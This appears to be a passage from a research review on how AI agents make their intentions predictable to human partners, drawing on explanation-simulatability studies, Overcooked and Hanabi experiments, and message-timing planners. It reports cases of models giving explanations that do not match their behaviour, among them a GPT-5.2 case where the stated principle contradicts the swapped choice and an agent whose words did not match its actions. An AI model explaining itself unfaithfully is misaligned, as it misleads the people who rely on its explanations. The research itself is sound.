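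In the same study, researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Predictions based on these false explanations were right only 38.2% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the model's normal explanations. A coin toss would have been right half the time, so readers would have done better to ignore the false explanations.

People's opinion of an explanation was a poor guide to its usefulness, as in the rescue-agent experiment by Zhang, Guo and colleagues. Ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how well it supported predictions, though raters agreed with each other moderately well (about 0.38).

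Hong and Roth supplied the missing baseline by having 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers before and after reading an explanation. The accuracy of their predictions depended far more on how the follow-up question differed from the original than on whether they had read the explanation.

| How the follow-up question differed | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
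| It reversed an assumption in the original | 36% | 40% |
| GPT-4 wrote a variation | 46% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 wrote a variation | 56% | 54% |
| Llama-3.3 wrote a variation | 58% | 58% |
| It replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| It added relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| It changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| All types together | 61.4% | 63.4% |

After seeing the explanations, people gave only about 15 more correct answers out of 700 when predicting GPT-4, a gain that could be due to chance or to taking a second look. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

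Participants' written reasons help explain the uneven results. Many participants assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer as before, which worked well when the question had hardly changed. Explanations helped most when they contained a rule that people could apply directly to the new question, and were little use when the new question changed a condition the explanation didn't cover. Sometimes a vivid detail led people away from a correct guess. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

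For an AI cook, this suggests that "I get a dish as soon as the soup is ready" would help a partner more than "I try to keep the kitchen running smoothly". The partner can check whether the soup is ready, but almost any action could fit the goal of keeping the kitchen running smoothly.

Later studies are much larger but have mostly used AI predictors, which aren't always good substitutes for people. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's inferences agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with each other. But Hong and Roth's AI predictor gave the same yes/no prediction as their participants only about 60% of the time.

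In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made judgements such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five AI predictors then guessed each model's judgement of a similar case, usually one that differed in one or two details. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model wrote them.

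A gain of five points means more when there is less room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues also calculated

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, it has removed a quarter of the errors. Across the models tested, explanations removed from 11% to about 37% of the errors.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although a reader who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

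A good explanation can also raise accuracy without revealing anything specific to the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), GPT-5-mini predicted how three small models would answer 1,204 questions about short passages. Reading a model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. But much of the benefit remained when GPT-5-mini read one model's reasoning and predicted a different model's answers. Reasoning from Llama-3 improved predictions of Llama-3 by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points on average. Much of that reasoning seems to have helped GPT-5-mini understand the passage, which any competent model would use to answer the questions.

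Mayne and colleagues did find that a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. The two results are compatible, since an explanation can be mostly about the task and still contain some information about the model that wrote it. A study of cooking agents could separate these two kinds of information by checking whether a description of one agent also helps people predict another. If it does, people may be learning about the game instead of the partner.

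The passage experiment also compared ways of presenting the same kind of evidence. A fixed template that quoted the sentence that most influenced the model's answer raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the influential evidence in smoother prose, the gain was only about 2 points. Naming the most influential word had almost no effect.

### How much of this applies to skill names

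More than 300 people took part in the experiments on movement. The evidence on explanations comes from Hong and Roth's 28 volunteers, Chen and colleagues' crowdworkers and thousands of AI predictions. These studies provide no direct evidence about skill names shown during a task. They also provide little evidence about displayed plans, since the Overcooked experiments that showed people an AI cook's predicted actions are mainly about coordination.

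The nearest case is the rescue-agent experiment, in which an agent acted and people read explanations of its behaviour in ordinary language. But they read whole explanations and had time to think about them. An AI partner in Overcooked would have only two or three words and a couple of seconds to explain itself.

A correct prediction is also harder to define when an agent could carry out its skill in several ways. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) deals with a similar problem in tasks such as writing summaries, where many outputs are acceptable. There, an explanation is precise if the model's output falls within the range the reader expected. By this standard, "fetch onion" could be precise even if the partner thought the cook might take either of two routes.

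A partner who is told the name of a skill is plausibly in roughly the same position as Fisac and colleagues' participants, who knew the robot's goal and had to predict how it would reach it. If so, names should help most in kitchens where the cook could be pursuing several goals but has only one sensible way to achieve each. When there are many ways to achieve a goal, the partner would still need to watch how the cook starts.

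Hong and Roth's results on confidence suggest a risk that a person who sees "fetch onion" will feel sure enough to step into the corridor, even if the label has barely improved their idea of where the cook is going. Without the label, they might have held back. Researchers who test skill names should therefore record confidence as well as accuracy.

### What clearer behaviour costs

An agent that takes a longer route so that people can understand it may waste time that the team needs. Yu Zhang and colleagues measured the extra steps with a simulated rover, in six sets of randomly generated problems. They counted only problems where they expected the ordinary plan to be hard to explain. Ordinary plans averaged 21.9 to 24.1 steps, depending on the set, and plans chosen for predictability averaged 23.4 to 26.3.

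The researchers describe the plans as about 10% longer, but by their step counts the increase averages 6.5% and ranges from 0.4% in one set to 11.6% in another. A program stood in for a human observer and supplied the labels in this simulation, so the figures measure the extra steps but not how much the plans would help a person.

An explicable plan may often be no less efficient. Yu Zhang and colleagues prepared 23 block-tower problems to train their program, and in 19 of them the most efficient plan was also the most explicable. An agent could follow its most efficient plan by default and look for a more explicable one only when the default is likely to confuse people.

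Whether a detour is worthwhile depends on what a wrong guess would cost. Suppose that a clearer plan takes the agent *c* extra steps, that each wrong guess by the partner costs the team *w* steps, and that the clearer plan lowers the chance of a wrong guess by *d*. The detour saves time on average if

*d* × *w* > *c*

The rover's clearer plan adds an average detour of 1.5 steps. If each wrong guess by its partner wastes ten steps, the plan must make a wrong guess at least 15 percentage points less likely to make up for the detour. If the partner can recover in three steps, the reduction must be at least 50 points. This calculation treats the agent's steps and the team's steps as equally valuable, which isn't true if the agent would otherwise have stood waiting for the soup.

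In Fisac and colleagues' test with real robots, a wrong guess could end the trial, so it made sense for the robot to take a longer route to make its plan clear. A similar detour would be harder to justify in Counter Circuit, where either cook can make soup alone and the partner may not need to predict much.

The partner also has to see the actions that reveal the plan. In the online test, people who had to guess before any robot moved did best with the efficient robot. A cook whose first few steps make its plan clear doesn't help a partner who is looking elsewhere. Fisac and colleagues suspect that robots should balance how predictable they are at several points in the task, instead of planning for just one.

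The person may also have to do the extra work. In Habibian and Losey's test with tennis balls, the clear teams sometimes left participants a ball on the far side of the table. People generally preferred these teams to the fast ones, but they liked teams even more when the division was clear and also gave them the nearest ball.

Announcing a skill in words would avoid the detour, but the person would have to spend time reading or listening. Fisac and colleagues chose to study movement partly because announcements may be impractical in some places, such as outdoors or in a busy factory.

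## Deciding what the agent should say and when

An agent that announces its skill doesn't need to take a detour to make its plan clear, but the announcement takes some of its partner's attention. A message is worth sending if it removes doubt while the partner can still act on it, and if it saves more time than it takes to read or hear.

Communication takes effort from both the speaker and the listener. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) draws on research into human conversation, where speakers work to put unfamiliar things into words and listeners work to understand them, especially when the context gives few clues. Once a team understands its task, signals that take less effort may work better. For example, one partner can feel which way the other is pushing a shared object. *Balancing Shared Autonomy with Human-Robot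 Communication* (Scalise, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) similarly argues that the benefit of a robot drawing on a person's knowledge disappears if communicating with the robot is taxing.

### Before and after the junction

Suppose an agent carrying an onion and a partner carrying a dish are walking towards each other in a ring-shaped kitchen. A central counter stands between them, and each can pass it on the left or the right of the screen. Both paths are one square wide, so if the cooks choose the same one, somebody has to back out and the pair loses eight steps. The agent can announce "I'll take the left path", and reading this costs the partner the equivalent of two steps. (All of these numbers are invented.)

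A partner who doesn't know which path the agent will take chooses the same one half the time. If they believe the announcement, and the agent does what it announces 90% of the time, the chance of a collision drops from 50% to 10%. So the message saves 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 steps on average, more than the two it takes.

Once the partner has entered one of the paths, the same message saves no steps. They have already chosen, and if they chose badly, they can see the agent coming. Reading the message still takes them two steps. The message is just as useless if the partner has watched the agent turn left, or if the left path is so much shorter that they already expected the agent to take it.

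If the partner moves at six steps a second and needs a second to notice the message, read it and change course, the message has to appear at least six steps before the junction. An agent that chooses its path only at the junction has nothing reliable to announce by then, so a designer may need to make it choose earlier and keep to its choice.

### What the message contains

The agent could announce its current skill, its next skill or its whole plan. It could also give a reason or make a request.

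| Content | Example | When it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current skill | "Fetching onion" | Just after the agent selects the skill | The agent's movements soon give it away |
| Next skill | "Dish next" | When the partner is about to choose their own next job | The agent may change its plan |
| Whole plan | "Onion, onion, dish, serve" | Before the game, or while a soup cooks | It takes longest to read and goes out of date easily |
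| Reason | "Left pot is full" | When the agent does something unexpected | The partner has to work out what to do about it |
| Request | "Please bring a dish" | When the agent needs something only the partner can provide | It interrupts the partner's own plan, and the agent may be wrong |

No experiment in this section compares all five, but there is some evidence on each. Long plans look risky for language-model agents, since the models Oota and colleagues tested on household tasks rarely followed their longer plans. The best evidence on requests and reasons comes from Nikolaidis and colleagues.

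In their experiment, a person and a robot had to agree which way to rotate a table before carrying it out of a room. One rotation left the robot facing the door, so its camera could see the exit. The other left it facing away, but the table's starting position made this rotation look shorter. Participants clicked a button to turn the table clockwise or counterclockwise and watched the result on video. If the participant and the robot chose opposite directions, the table didn't move.

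One robot showed its preference only by trying to turn the table. Another could also tell the person, "Let's rotate the table clockwise." A third could say, "I think I know the best way of doing the task." A planner decided when speaking was worthwhile, so the robots did not speak to everyone. The planner could also give way to a person who kept insisting.

Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 200 people online. They removed those who had wanted the robot's rotation from the start, failed an attention check or left data incomplete, which left 151. Everyone who worked with the commanding robot switched to the better rotation, compared with 60% of those with the silent one. The two groups rated the robot's trustworthiness similarly.

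The robot that claimed to know the best way did not have a similar effect, and many participants doubted its claim. In a follow-up study, the robot gave a specific reason instead: "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera." This made people significantly more likely to adapt.

A command names the robot's preferred action, and a specific reason lets a person infer that action, but saying "I think I know the best way" does neither. Movement alone is also ambiguous, because a robot that pushes the wrong way might be broken.

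The vague claim looked more promising in an earlier test, where most of the roughly 40 participants became very willing to adapt after hearing it. But they heard it at the start of their second round with the robot, so practice may explain part of the change.

The researchers contrast their results with a driving study by Koo and others, in which people drove poorly with messages about what the car was doing, such as braking, and better with messages about why, such as an obstacle ahead. A driver can look for the obstacle, but participants in the table task could not check the robot's claim. Cooks in Overcooked are more like the driver, because they can see at a glance whether the left pot is full.

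The success of commands may not carry over to cooking. The researchers had decided in advance which rotation was better, so following the robot was always right, but a cooking agent often knows no more than its partner. The participants also chose between only two directions. Finally, someone who obeys a command may still not know what the robot will do next.

### How a planner decides whether to speak

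The planner in the table task estimates two probabilities for each person. *Adaptability* is the chance that the person switches to the robot's rotation after the robot pushes against them, and *compliance* is the chance that they switch after a command. The planner starts with estimates based on earlier participants and updates them as the person responds.

Finishing with the better rotation earns 20 points and finishing with the worse one earns 15. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. In a simplified version of the choice, a robot facing a stubborn partner can give way now and earn 15. Or it can spend one step on a command, which works with probability *c*, and give way if it fails. Speaking is better if

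0.9 × (20*c* + 15(1 − *c*)) > 15

which is true when *c* is above one third. The full planner also takes into account what the robot learns from the person's response.

*Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) lets a robot choose among several kinds of message. In the paper's kitchen task, a person made four sandwiches while a robot arm poured four cups of juice. The two could not work at the same station at once. The robot could announce its next action and location, ask "Where are you going?" or request that the person make the next sandwich at a particular station.

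The robot can't observe the person's destination, so it keeps a probability for each place they might be heading. It predicts what could follow from each available movement or message, including how the person might react. It then chooses the option with the highest expected reward, and repeats the process every 0.3 seconds. Researchers call this kind of problem a *partially observable Markov decision process*.

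The planner also charges the robot for each message. The charge is

*a* × *b*^(1 − *t*/*h*)

where *t* is the time since the last message and *h* is the length of the period in which another message counts as an interruption. Unhelkar and colleagues set *a* to 1, *b* to 15 and *h* to three seconds. A second message therefore costs nearly 15 if it comes immediately, 6.1 after one second and 2.5 after two. From three seconds onwards, it costs 1. The robot also loses points if it announces an action and doesn't carry it out, which encourages it to keep its announcements accurate.

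Fifteen people worked with this robot, with a silent one, and with one that followed fixed rules for speaking. Under these rules, the robot announced each new activity, asked a question when it was unsure where the person was going, and made a request when it expected the two to get in each other's way. It stayed silent for a while after each message.

| Robot | Messages, on average | Time taken | Team reward |
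|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 95.4 seconds | −292.2 |
| Fixed rules | 4.4 | 98.7 seconds | −312.2 |
| Planner | 5.4 | 88.4 seconds | −236.4 |

The reward subtracts points for time and collisions, so a figure closer to zero is better. The planner's reward was significantly better than either alternative's. The differences in time also favored the planner but could be due to chance.

The planner produced more speech than the fixed rules did, so its advantage did not come from talking less. In one recorded session, it first asked the person to use station 2 because it predicted a conflict, and did not repeat the request once they went there. Later, it stayed silent when it was confident about where the person was going. It also announced one of its own actions twice for no good reason.

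Some of the planner's improvement over the robot with fixed rules may come from choosing movements and messages together, not just from the messages. The robot with fixed rules planned its movements as if it couldn't speak.

Unhelkar and colleagues also had to guess how people would react to messages. The planner learned how people move around the kitchen from recordings of three people working without messages, so the researchers set the effects of talking by hand. For example, they assumed that people would answer 90% of the robot's questions, which may be far too optimistic in a faster game.

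### Messages in a kitchen at full speed

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), human players made burgers with an agent built on GPT-4o mini. The kitchen was ring-shaped, with narrow aisles. The same ingredient could go into several burgers, so a player couldn't tell from a single action which order the agent was working on. The pan caught fire if nobody took cooked beef off the heat in time.

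Eighty people took part, and the analysis covered 68 of them. In one group, both the person and the agent could send messages. In the second group only the agent could, in the third only the person could, and in the fourth neither could. The agent wrote sentences of fewer than ten words. People moved their cook with the keyboard and sent ready-made messages, such as a request for a plate, by clicking buttons with the mouse.

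Each person played three games with each of two agents. One agent had an extra module that inferred the player's habits and plans. The table shows the average results for each agent, using each person's best score with that agent. Ratings are out of five.

| Who could send messages | Score | "I can understand agent" | Easy to score high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 164.4 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Agent only | 169.1 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
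| Person only | 172.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Neither | 179.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Teams without messages scored highest, and teams with two-way messages scored lowest. The gap was 14.7 points, slightly less than the value of one lettuce burger. Teams with two-way messages also averaged 0.77 more failures (such as missed orders and pan fires) per game than teams in which only the person could send messages.

The effect of communication on scores was statistically significant, but each group had only 16 to 18 people, so differences in skill could have affected the size of the gap. It is also hard to know what made two-way communication worse, because the vast majority of people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game on average.

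Participants said that sending messages added to their workload and hurt their performance. Most people who could receive messages said they had trouble paying attention to them and watched the agent's actions instead. These reports come from open-ended questions, and the study did not measure workload on a scale. The reports are consistent with the ratings in the table, where the two groups that received messages found it harder to score well.

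Those groups also gave the lowest ratings for understanding the agent, though the study doesn't report a test of this difference. Some people noticed that the agent's words didn't match its actions, which may have made the agent harder to understand.

### Feeling informed and performing well

Some of the burger players said the agent's messages helped them avoid jobs it was already doing, but teams that received messages scored no better than the others. This could happen if a message occasionally saves a player from chopping lettuce the team doesn't need, but watching for messages distracts them throughout the game. Players will remember the messages that helped, but may not realize they burnt the beef because they were reading one.

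Results were similarly mixed for the agent that inferred people's plans. Shao Zhang and colleagues report that players felt this agent understood them better, but it did not reliably raise their scores. The first finding is also uncertain, because in the group where only people could send messages, the average rating was 3.59 for this agent and 4.00 for the ordinary one, the opposite of the reported effect.

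Conversely, Unhelkar and colleagues' planner improved the team's reward, but people's ratings of the three robots did not differ significantly. A designer who chose messages by asking people how well informed they felt could therefore keep distracting messages and drop useful ones. Hong and Roth's results are another reason for caution about such ratings, because explanations made people much more confident without clearly improving their predictions.

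Several differences could explain why messages helped in the juice kitchen but not in the burger kitchen. The juice robot spoke aloud, so people could keep their eyes on their work, while the burger agent's messages appeared in a separate text box. The juice robot could also speak whenever its planner predicted a benefit, and it spoke about once every 16 seconds. Unless the player sent a message, the burger agent considered sending one only every 25 steps, so it could easily pass a junction before its next chance to speak.

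No experiment has changed just one of these things. A short label above the cook's head might be less distracting than a text box, but someone would have to test it at full speed.

### Words, movement, lights and drawn paths

An agent can announce a skill with lights or gestures as well as words. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a wheeled robot to signal to people nearby. One was a strip of coloured lights, and the other was a small humanoid robot, mounted on top of the wheeled one, that spoke, gestured and turned its head. For a left turn, for example, yellow light swept along the strip, whereas the small robot looked left, pointed and said "Turning left."

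The analysis included 97 people who watched videos online and 139 who saw the robot in a Munich museum. After each signal, they chose its meaning from a list and rated how easy it was to understand. The table combines both settings.

| Signal | Correct with speech and gestures | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for attention | 85% | 39% |
| About to turn | 77% | 33% |
| Error | 91% | 77% |
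| Path blocked | 54% | 77% |

People also found speech and gestures easier to understand for the first three signals. The advantage was largest for attention and turning, where a light has no obvious meaning. Lights worked better for errors, probably because people already associate red with a fault.

The blocked-path result is less favourable to lights than it looks. The study counted "an error occurred" as the correct answer, and the lights pulsed red in the same way for an error and an obstacle, so people could be right without knowing that anything was in the way. The small robot asked people to clear the obstacle, which they could reasonably have taken as a request for attention. When it gestured without speaking, only 28% chose "an error occurred".

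Across all the signals, people chose the correct meaning 65% of the time online but only 35% of the time in the museum. The ease score, based on five-point ratings, fell from 3.33 to 2.95. The drop was larger for lights than for speech and gestures. Schreiter and colleagues suggest that noise, distractions and viewing angles contributed. The museum visitors were only watching, so a person who also had work to do might miss even more.

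This evidence supports having a cooking agent announce a skill in words rather than with coloured lights, and not relying on online tests alone. It doesn't show whether speech, gestures or head movement helped most, because they were usually combined.

An advantage of communicating through movement is that the partner is often watching anyway, as the burger players were. But movement can be a weak way to request something. In the table task, only 60% of people changed their plan when the robot relied on movement alone. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) describes a planner for a mobile robot that combines movement with explicit signals and considers how both will affect a person's decisions.

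A drawn path would be easy to add to Overcooked. A line from the cook to the left pot would show the route, which "put onion in pot" does not, and people could see it without looking away from the kitchen. But the line would have to move whenever the agent changed course, and lines from several agents could become confusing. None of these experiments tested drawn paths.

Pictures can also help before the agent acts. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) describes a robot that turns an instruction into an image of the finished result and then works towards it. If the image is wrong, the person may have time to step in before the robot moves anything.

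### Rules for a cooking agent

The rules below are a proposal based on these findings and the junction example, and no one has tested them as a set.

The agent should time its messages by the partner's next decision. It should send a message about the left path at least a second before the partner has to choose a path, and a message about the next skill just before the partner finishes their current job. A fixed timer will miss many of these moments. When the agent has nothing urgent to add, it should leave a few seconds between messages. Three seconds is a reasonable starting point, but Unhelkar and colleagues chose that figure for their own task, so it needs testing.

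Messages during play should be two or three words long and name an object or a place. If a person reads four words a second, a ten-word sentence takes 2.5 seconds to read, or 15 game steps, while "left path" takes half a second, or three steps. Reasons can be just as short if the person can check them, as with "left pot full". Longer explanations and whole plans should come before the game or during a pause.

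Requests should be rare and specific. "Please bring a dish" is better than "help with the soup". The agent should avoid asking questions that need a typed or clicked answer, since players in the burger game almost never sent messages, even when they had buttons for it. It can often learn more easily by watching which way the partner goes.

Corrections save more steps than first announcements. If the agent announces the left path, the partner heads for the right one, and the agent then switches to the right path without saying so, they are certain to collide. A correction as reliable as the first announcement reduces the chance of a collision from 100% to 10%, so it saves 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 steps, compared with 3.2 for the first announcement. The agent should therefore correct itself immediately, even if it has only just spoken. "Now right path" makes the change clear, whereas the partner may not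 notice if the agent only replaces one label with another. If it is too late for the partner to respond, the agent should keep to its original path or give way.

The agent also needs to check that the partner has understood. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) argues that both sides need to verify that they understand the information they exchange in the same way. In the kitchen, the partner's next move gives some evidence of whether the message was understood. If the agent announces the left path and the partner turns left too, the partner may have missed the message or had no time to act on it. Giving way would then be safer than repeating the message.

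The agent should stay silent when the partner can already see what it is doing, has no decision to make or has no time to respond. If the agent always announces a change of plan, a partner who has learned this can take silence to mean that the last announced plan still holds. One unannounced change could be enough to make the partner stop relying on silence in this way.

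## How knowing the partner's plan affects coordination

In Coordination Ring, two cooks can work equally well going clockwise or anticlockwise, as long as both go the same way. If one has learned to go clockwise and the other anticlockwise, they will keep blocking each other.

A shared habit like this is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither cook can do better by changing direction alone. Cooks who start with different habits may take a while to reach one. If both notice the problem and turn round, they block each other again. If each independently turns round half the time, only half of their attempts will have exactly one cook turning. A person who knew which way the agent always goes could fix the problem at once.

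### Say-Select

*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) illustrates the problem with a small game called Say-Select. Two players, Alice and Bob, have five balls in front of them, some worth +1 point and the rest −1. Alice can see the values, but Bob is blindfolded. On each turn, Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. After Bob picks up a ball, it goes back on the table with a value of −1.

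Most people would probably play this the same way. Alice says the number of a good ball and Bob picks up that ball. When no good balls are left, Alice repeats her last number. Bob knows that picking up this ball again would lose a point, so he takes the repetition as a signal to quit. If balls 1 and 5 are good, Alice says "1", "5", "5" and the pair scores 2.

But Bob could also pick up ball 2 when Alice says "1", ball 3 when she says "2", and so on, with "5" meaning ball 1. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match five numbers with five balls, and each works perfectly if both players use it. If Alice and Bob each chose a code at random, on average they would choose the same one once in 120 games, and Bob would pick up the ball Alice meant one time in five.

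*Reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, gives no reason to prefer the natural code. Hu and Sadigh show two different plans that Bob learned in separate training runs. Each works perfectly with the Alice from the same run, but a person would struggle to follow either.

The same thing happens in Hanabi. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard and colleagues, 2019) reports that learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero together. Later agents became much better at playing with unfamiliar AI partners, but this didn't always carry over to people. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects published scores, out of a maximum of 25.

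| Learned agent | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar AI partners | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | No score listed |
| SAD+AUX, a variant of SAD | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The studies behind these scores used different conditions, so small differences mean little. But the drop from 21.1 to 9.2 is large, and suggests that AI agents can share conventions that people don't know. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for pairs of people on an online Hanabi site.

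Other-Play is meant to prevent arbitrary conventions, but some versions of the agent still use a colour hint as a signal to discard the fifth card. A human player could easily take the same hint to mean "play this card".

### Steering training towards one convention

Hu and Sadigh's method lets a person choose the convention in words before the agent trains. In Say-Select, the instruction for Bob was "I should select the same number as my partner". A language model reads this along with a short description of what Alice has just said, and gives a probability for each of Bob's possible actions. When Bob isn't trying out random moves, he chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

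Q(*a*) + λ log p(*a*)

Here Q(*a*) is the agent's estimate of the future reward from action *a*, p(*a*) is the probability the language model assigns to *a*, and λ sets how much weight the instruction gets.

Suppose Alice says "1", and the language model gives ball 1 a probability of 0.6 and ball 2 a probability of 0.1 (both invented for this example). Hu and Sadigh set λ to 0.25 in this game, so ball 1 gets an advantage of 0.25 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.45. Bob will prefer ball 1 unless he expects ball 2 to earn at least about 0.45 points more, and early in training he has no reason to expect this. Once he starts to pick up the ball that Alice names, Alice earns more by naming good balls, and both learn the natural code.

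All ten training runs with the instruction ended in the natural plan. The instruction doesn't mention quitting, and the language model, GPT-J, could not work out when Bob should quit, so Bob learned that from the rewards. The language model only had to influence which of the equally good plans Bob learned.

Hu and Sadigh used two conventions for hints in Hanabi. Players give some hints to show that a card is ready to play and others to protect a card the team must not lose. Experienced players often use colour hints for the first purpose and number hints for the second, but the reverse works just as well. The researchers wrote an instruction for each convention and asked GPT-3.5 whether each possible action fitted it, given the partner's last move. At the start of training, an action that got a "yes" had an advantage of 0.15 over one that got a "no". The researchers repeatedly halved this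 advantage, to below 0.01 by the end.

The resulting agents relied much more on the kind of hint named in their instruction. When playing with copies of themselves, the colour agent averaged 23.78 points and the number agent 23.92, while an agent trained without an instruction averaged 23.96. The instruction changed the convention but barely lowered the score. With a simpler version of the instruction, GPT-3.5 answered about 3% of the questions wrongly, but training still produced nearly identical agents.

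The method helps much less when the agent is already trained. When Hu and Sadigh added the language model's preferences to such an agent, its score with the colour agent rose only from 21.86 to 22.04, and its score with the number agent from 21.13 to 21.30. If a trained agent can't easily adopt a person's convention, the alternative is to tell the person what convention the agent uses.

### What ten Hanabi players gained from an instruction

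Hu and Sadigh tested this with ten people. In random order, each person played with the agent trained without an instruction, with one of the two instructed agents without seeing its instruction, and with the other after reading its instruction. The last column below is the total points divided by the number of games the team didn't lose.

| Partner | Average score ± standard error | Games lost | Average in games not lost |
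|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without an instruction | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed, but the player had not read the instruction | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed, and the player had read the instruction | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

Players who had read the instruction scored an average of 10.9 points more than players who hadn't. Most of this gap comes from lost games, because a team that plays three wrong cards scores zero however well it was doing. If the players who hadn't read the instruction had lost only one game in ten and still averaged 19.5 in the rest, their overall average would have been about 17.6. The instruction seems to have helped mainly by preventing misunderstandings that end games early.

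When people didn't know which convention an agent had been trained to follow, they scored no better with it than with the ordinary agent, even though the convention was one that people use. They could have guessed that a colour hint meant "play this card", but that guess would have been wrong with the number agent.

Ten people is a very small sample. The standard error estimates how much an average would vary if the researchers repeated the test with new players. If the two sets of scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.18² + 3.23²), or about 3.9 points, so the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points. Hu and Sadigh call the higher scores significant but don't report a test. If the instruction had no effect and the games were unrelated, a gap in lost games at least as large as 1 versus 6 would arise by chance about 6% of the time.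 The instruction probably helped, but by how much is very uncertain.

The players also read a description of the agent's strategy before the game, rather than labels for its skills during play. They learned how the agent would respond to each kind of hint and what it was likely to do otherwise, and because the game was turn-based, they could think about this before every move. In Overcooked, a label such as "Fetch onion" describes a single choice, and the partner has a second or two to use it. A closer equivalent to the Hanabi instruction would be a briefing such as "I always go round clockwise and leave the serving to you." The Hanabi result is good evidence for briefings like this but only weak evidence for labels during play.

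### Forecasts of the next three moves

Players in a fast game have little time to read but may be able to glance at an arrow. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this in the cooking game Overcooked with agents that choose one move at a time and have no readable plan. They trained a separate program to forecast each agent's next three actions from the last ten steps. The program learned from recordings of the agent playing with itself and with AI partners of varied skill. The screen showed the forecasts as arrows and icons on the kitchen floor, where the agent was likely to be.

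The 87 participants formed three groups. One saw the program's forecasts, one saw random forecasts and one saw no forecasts. Each participant played ten games, one with each of two agents in each of five kitchens. One agent had trained only with copies of itself, and the other had trained with a variety of partners. The researchers removed a few broken games and analysed the remaining 860.

| Kitchen | Forecast accuracy, agent trained with copies | Forecast accuracy, agent trained with varied partners | Higher rewards with the program's forecasts? |
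|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 82% | 87% | Yes |
| Double Rings | 62% | 78% | Yes |
| Double Counters | 66% | 77% | Yes |
| Matrix | 60% | 77% | Yes |
| Clear Division | 78% | 83% | No |

Teams earned significantly higher rewards with the program's forecasts than without them in the first four kitchens. In Double Rings, the cooks must choose paths and divide the work. Coordination is easier in Double Counters, but conflicts do more harm, and Matrix has several reasonable ways to work together. The forecasts didn't help in Clear Division, where one cook fills the pots at the top of the kitchen while the other serves, and their paths hardly cross. Poor accuracy doesn't explain this, because the forecasts there were among the most accurate. Wang and colleagues watched replays and found that most teams used the obvious division of work, which left little for the forecasts to improve.

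Another possible reason is that participants had learned to predict the two agents without help. Everyone played the kitchens in the same order, and Clear Division came last, after eight games with these agents. If some people had started with Clear Division, the researchers could have told the two explanations apart.

The game ran at five steps a second, so three actions covered only 0.6 seconds. This can be enough at a junction, where the first arrow may reveal the whole route. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent can reach the serving counter by an upper or a lower path. The agent trained with varied partners takes the upper path, but the one trained with copies of itself takes the lower path even though the human player is standing in it. A player who sees the arrow can step aside before the two collide.

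The forecasts were useful even though they were often wrong. With human partners, the program correctly predicted 60% to 87% of individual actions, depending on the agent and the kitchen. If each of three predictions had an independent 77% chance of being right, all three would be right only 46% of the time. In the published figures, accuracy was lower with people than with AI partners in seven of the ten cases, though the text says eight. Wang and colleagues suggest that people vary more than the AI partners in the recordings. A person can also get in the agent's way and force it to do something else.

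Random forecasts did not improve rewards, so the benefit of the real ones didn't come just from having arrows on the screen. Participants didn't know the random arrows were meaningless, and tended to rate their satisfaction with them 3 or 4 out of 7. Random arrows may be fairly easy to ignore, because the agent's next step often contradicts them a fifth of a second later. A wrong skill name could mislead a partner for longer, since "fetch onion" might look right until the agent picked up a dish.

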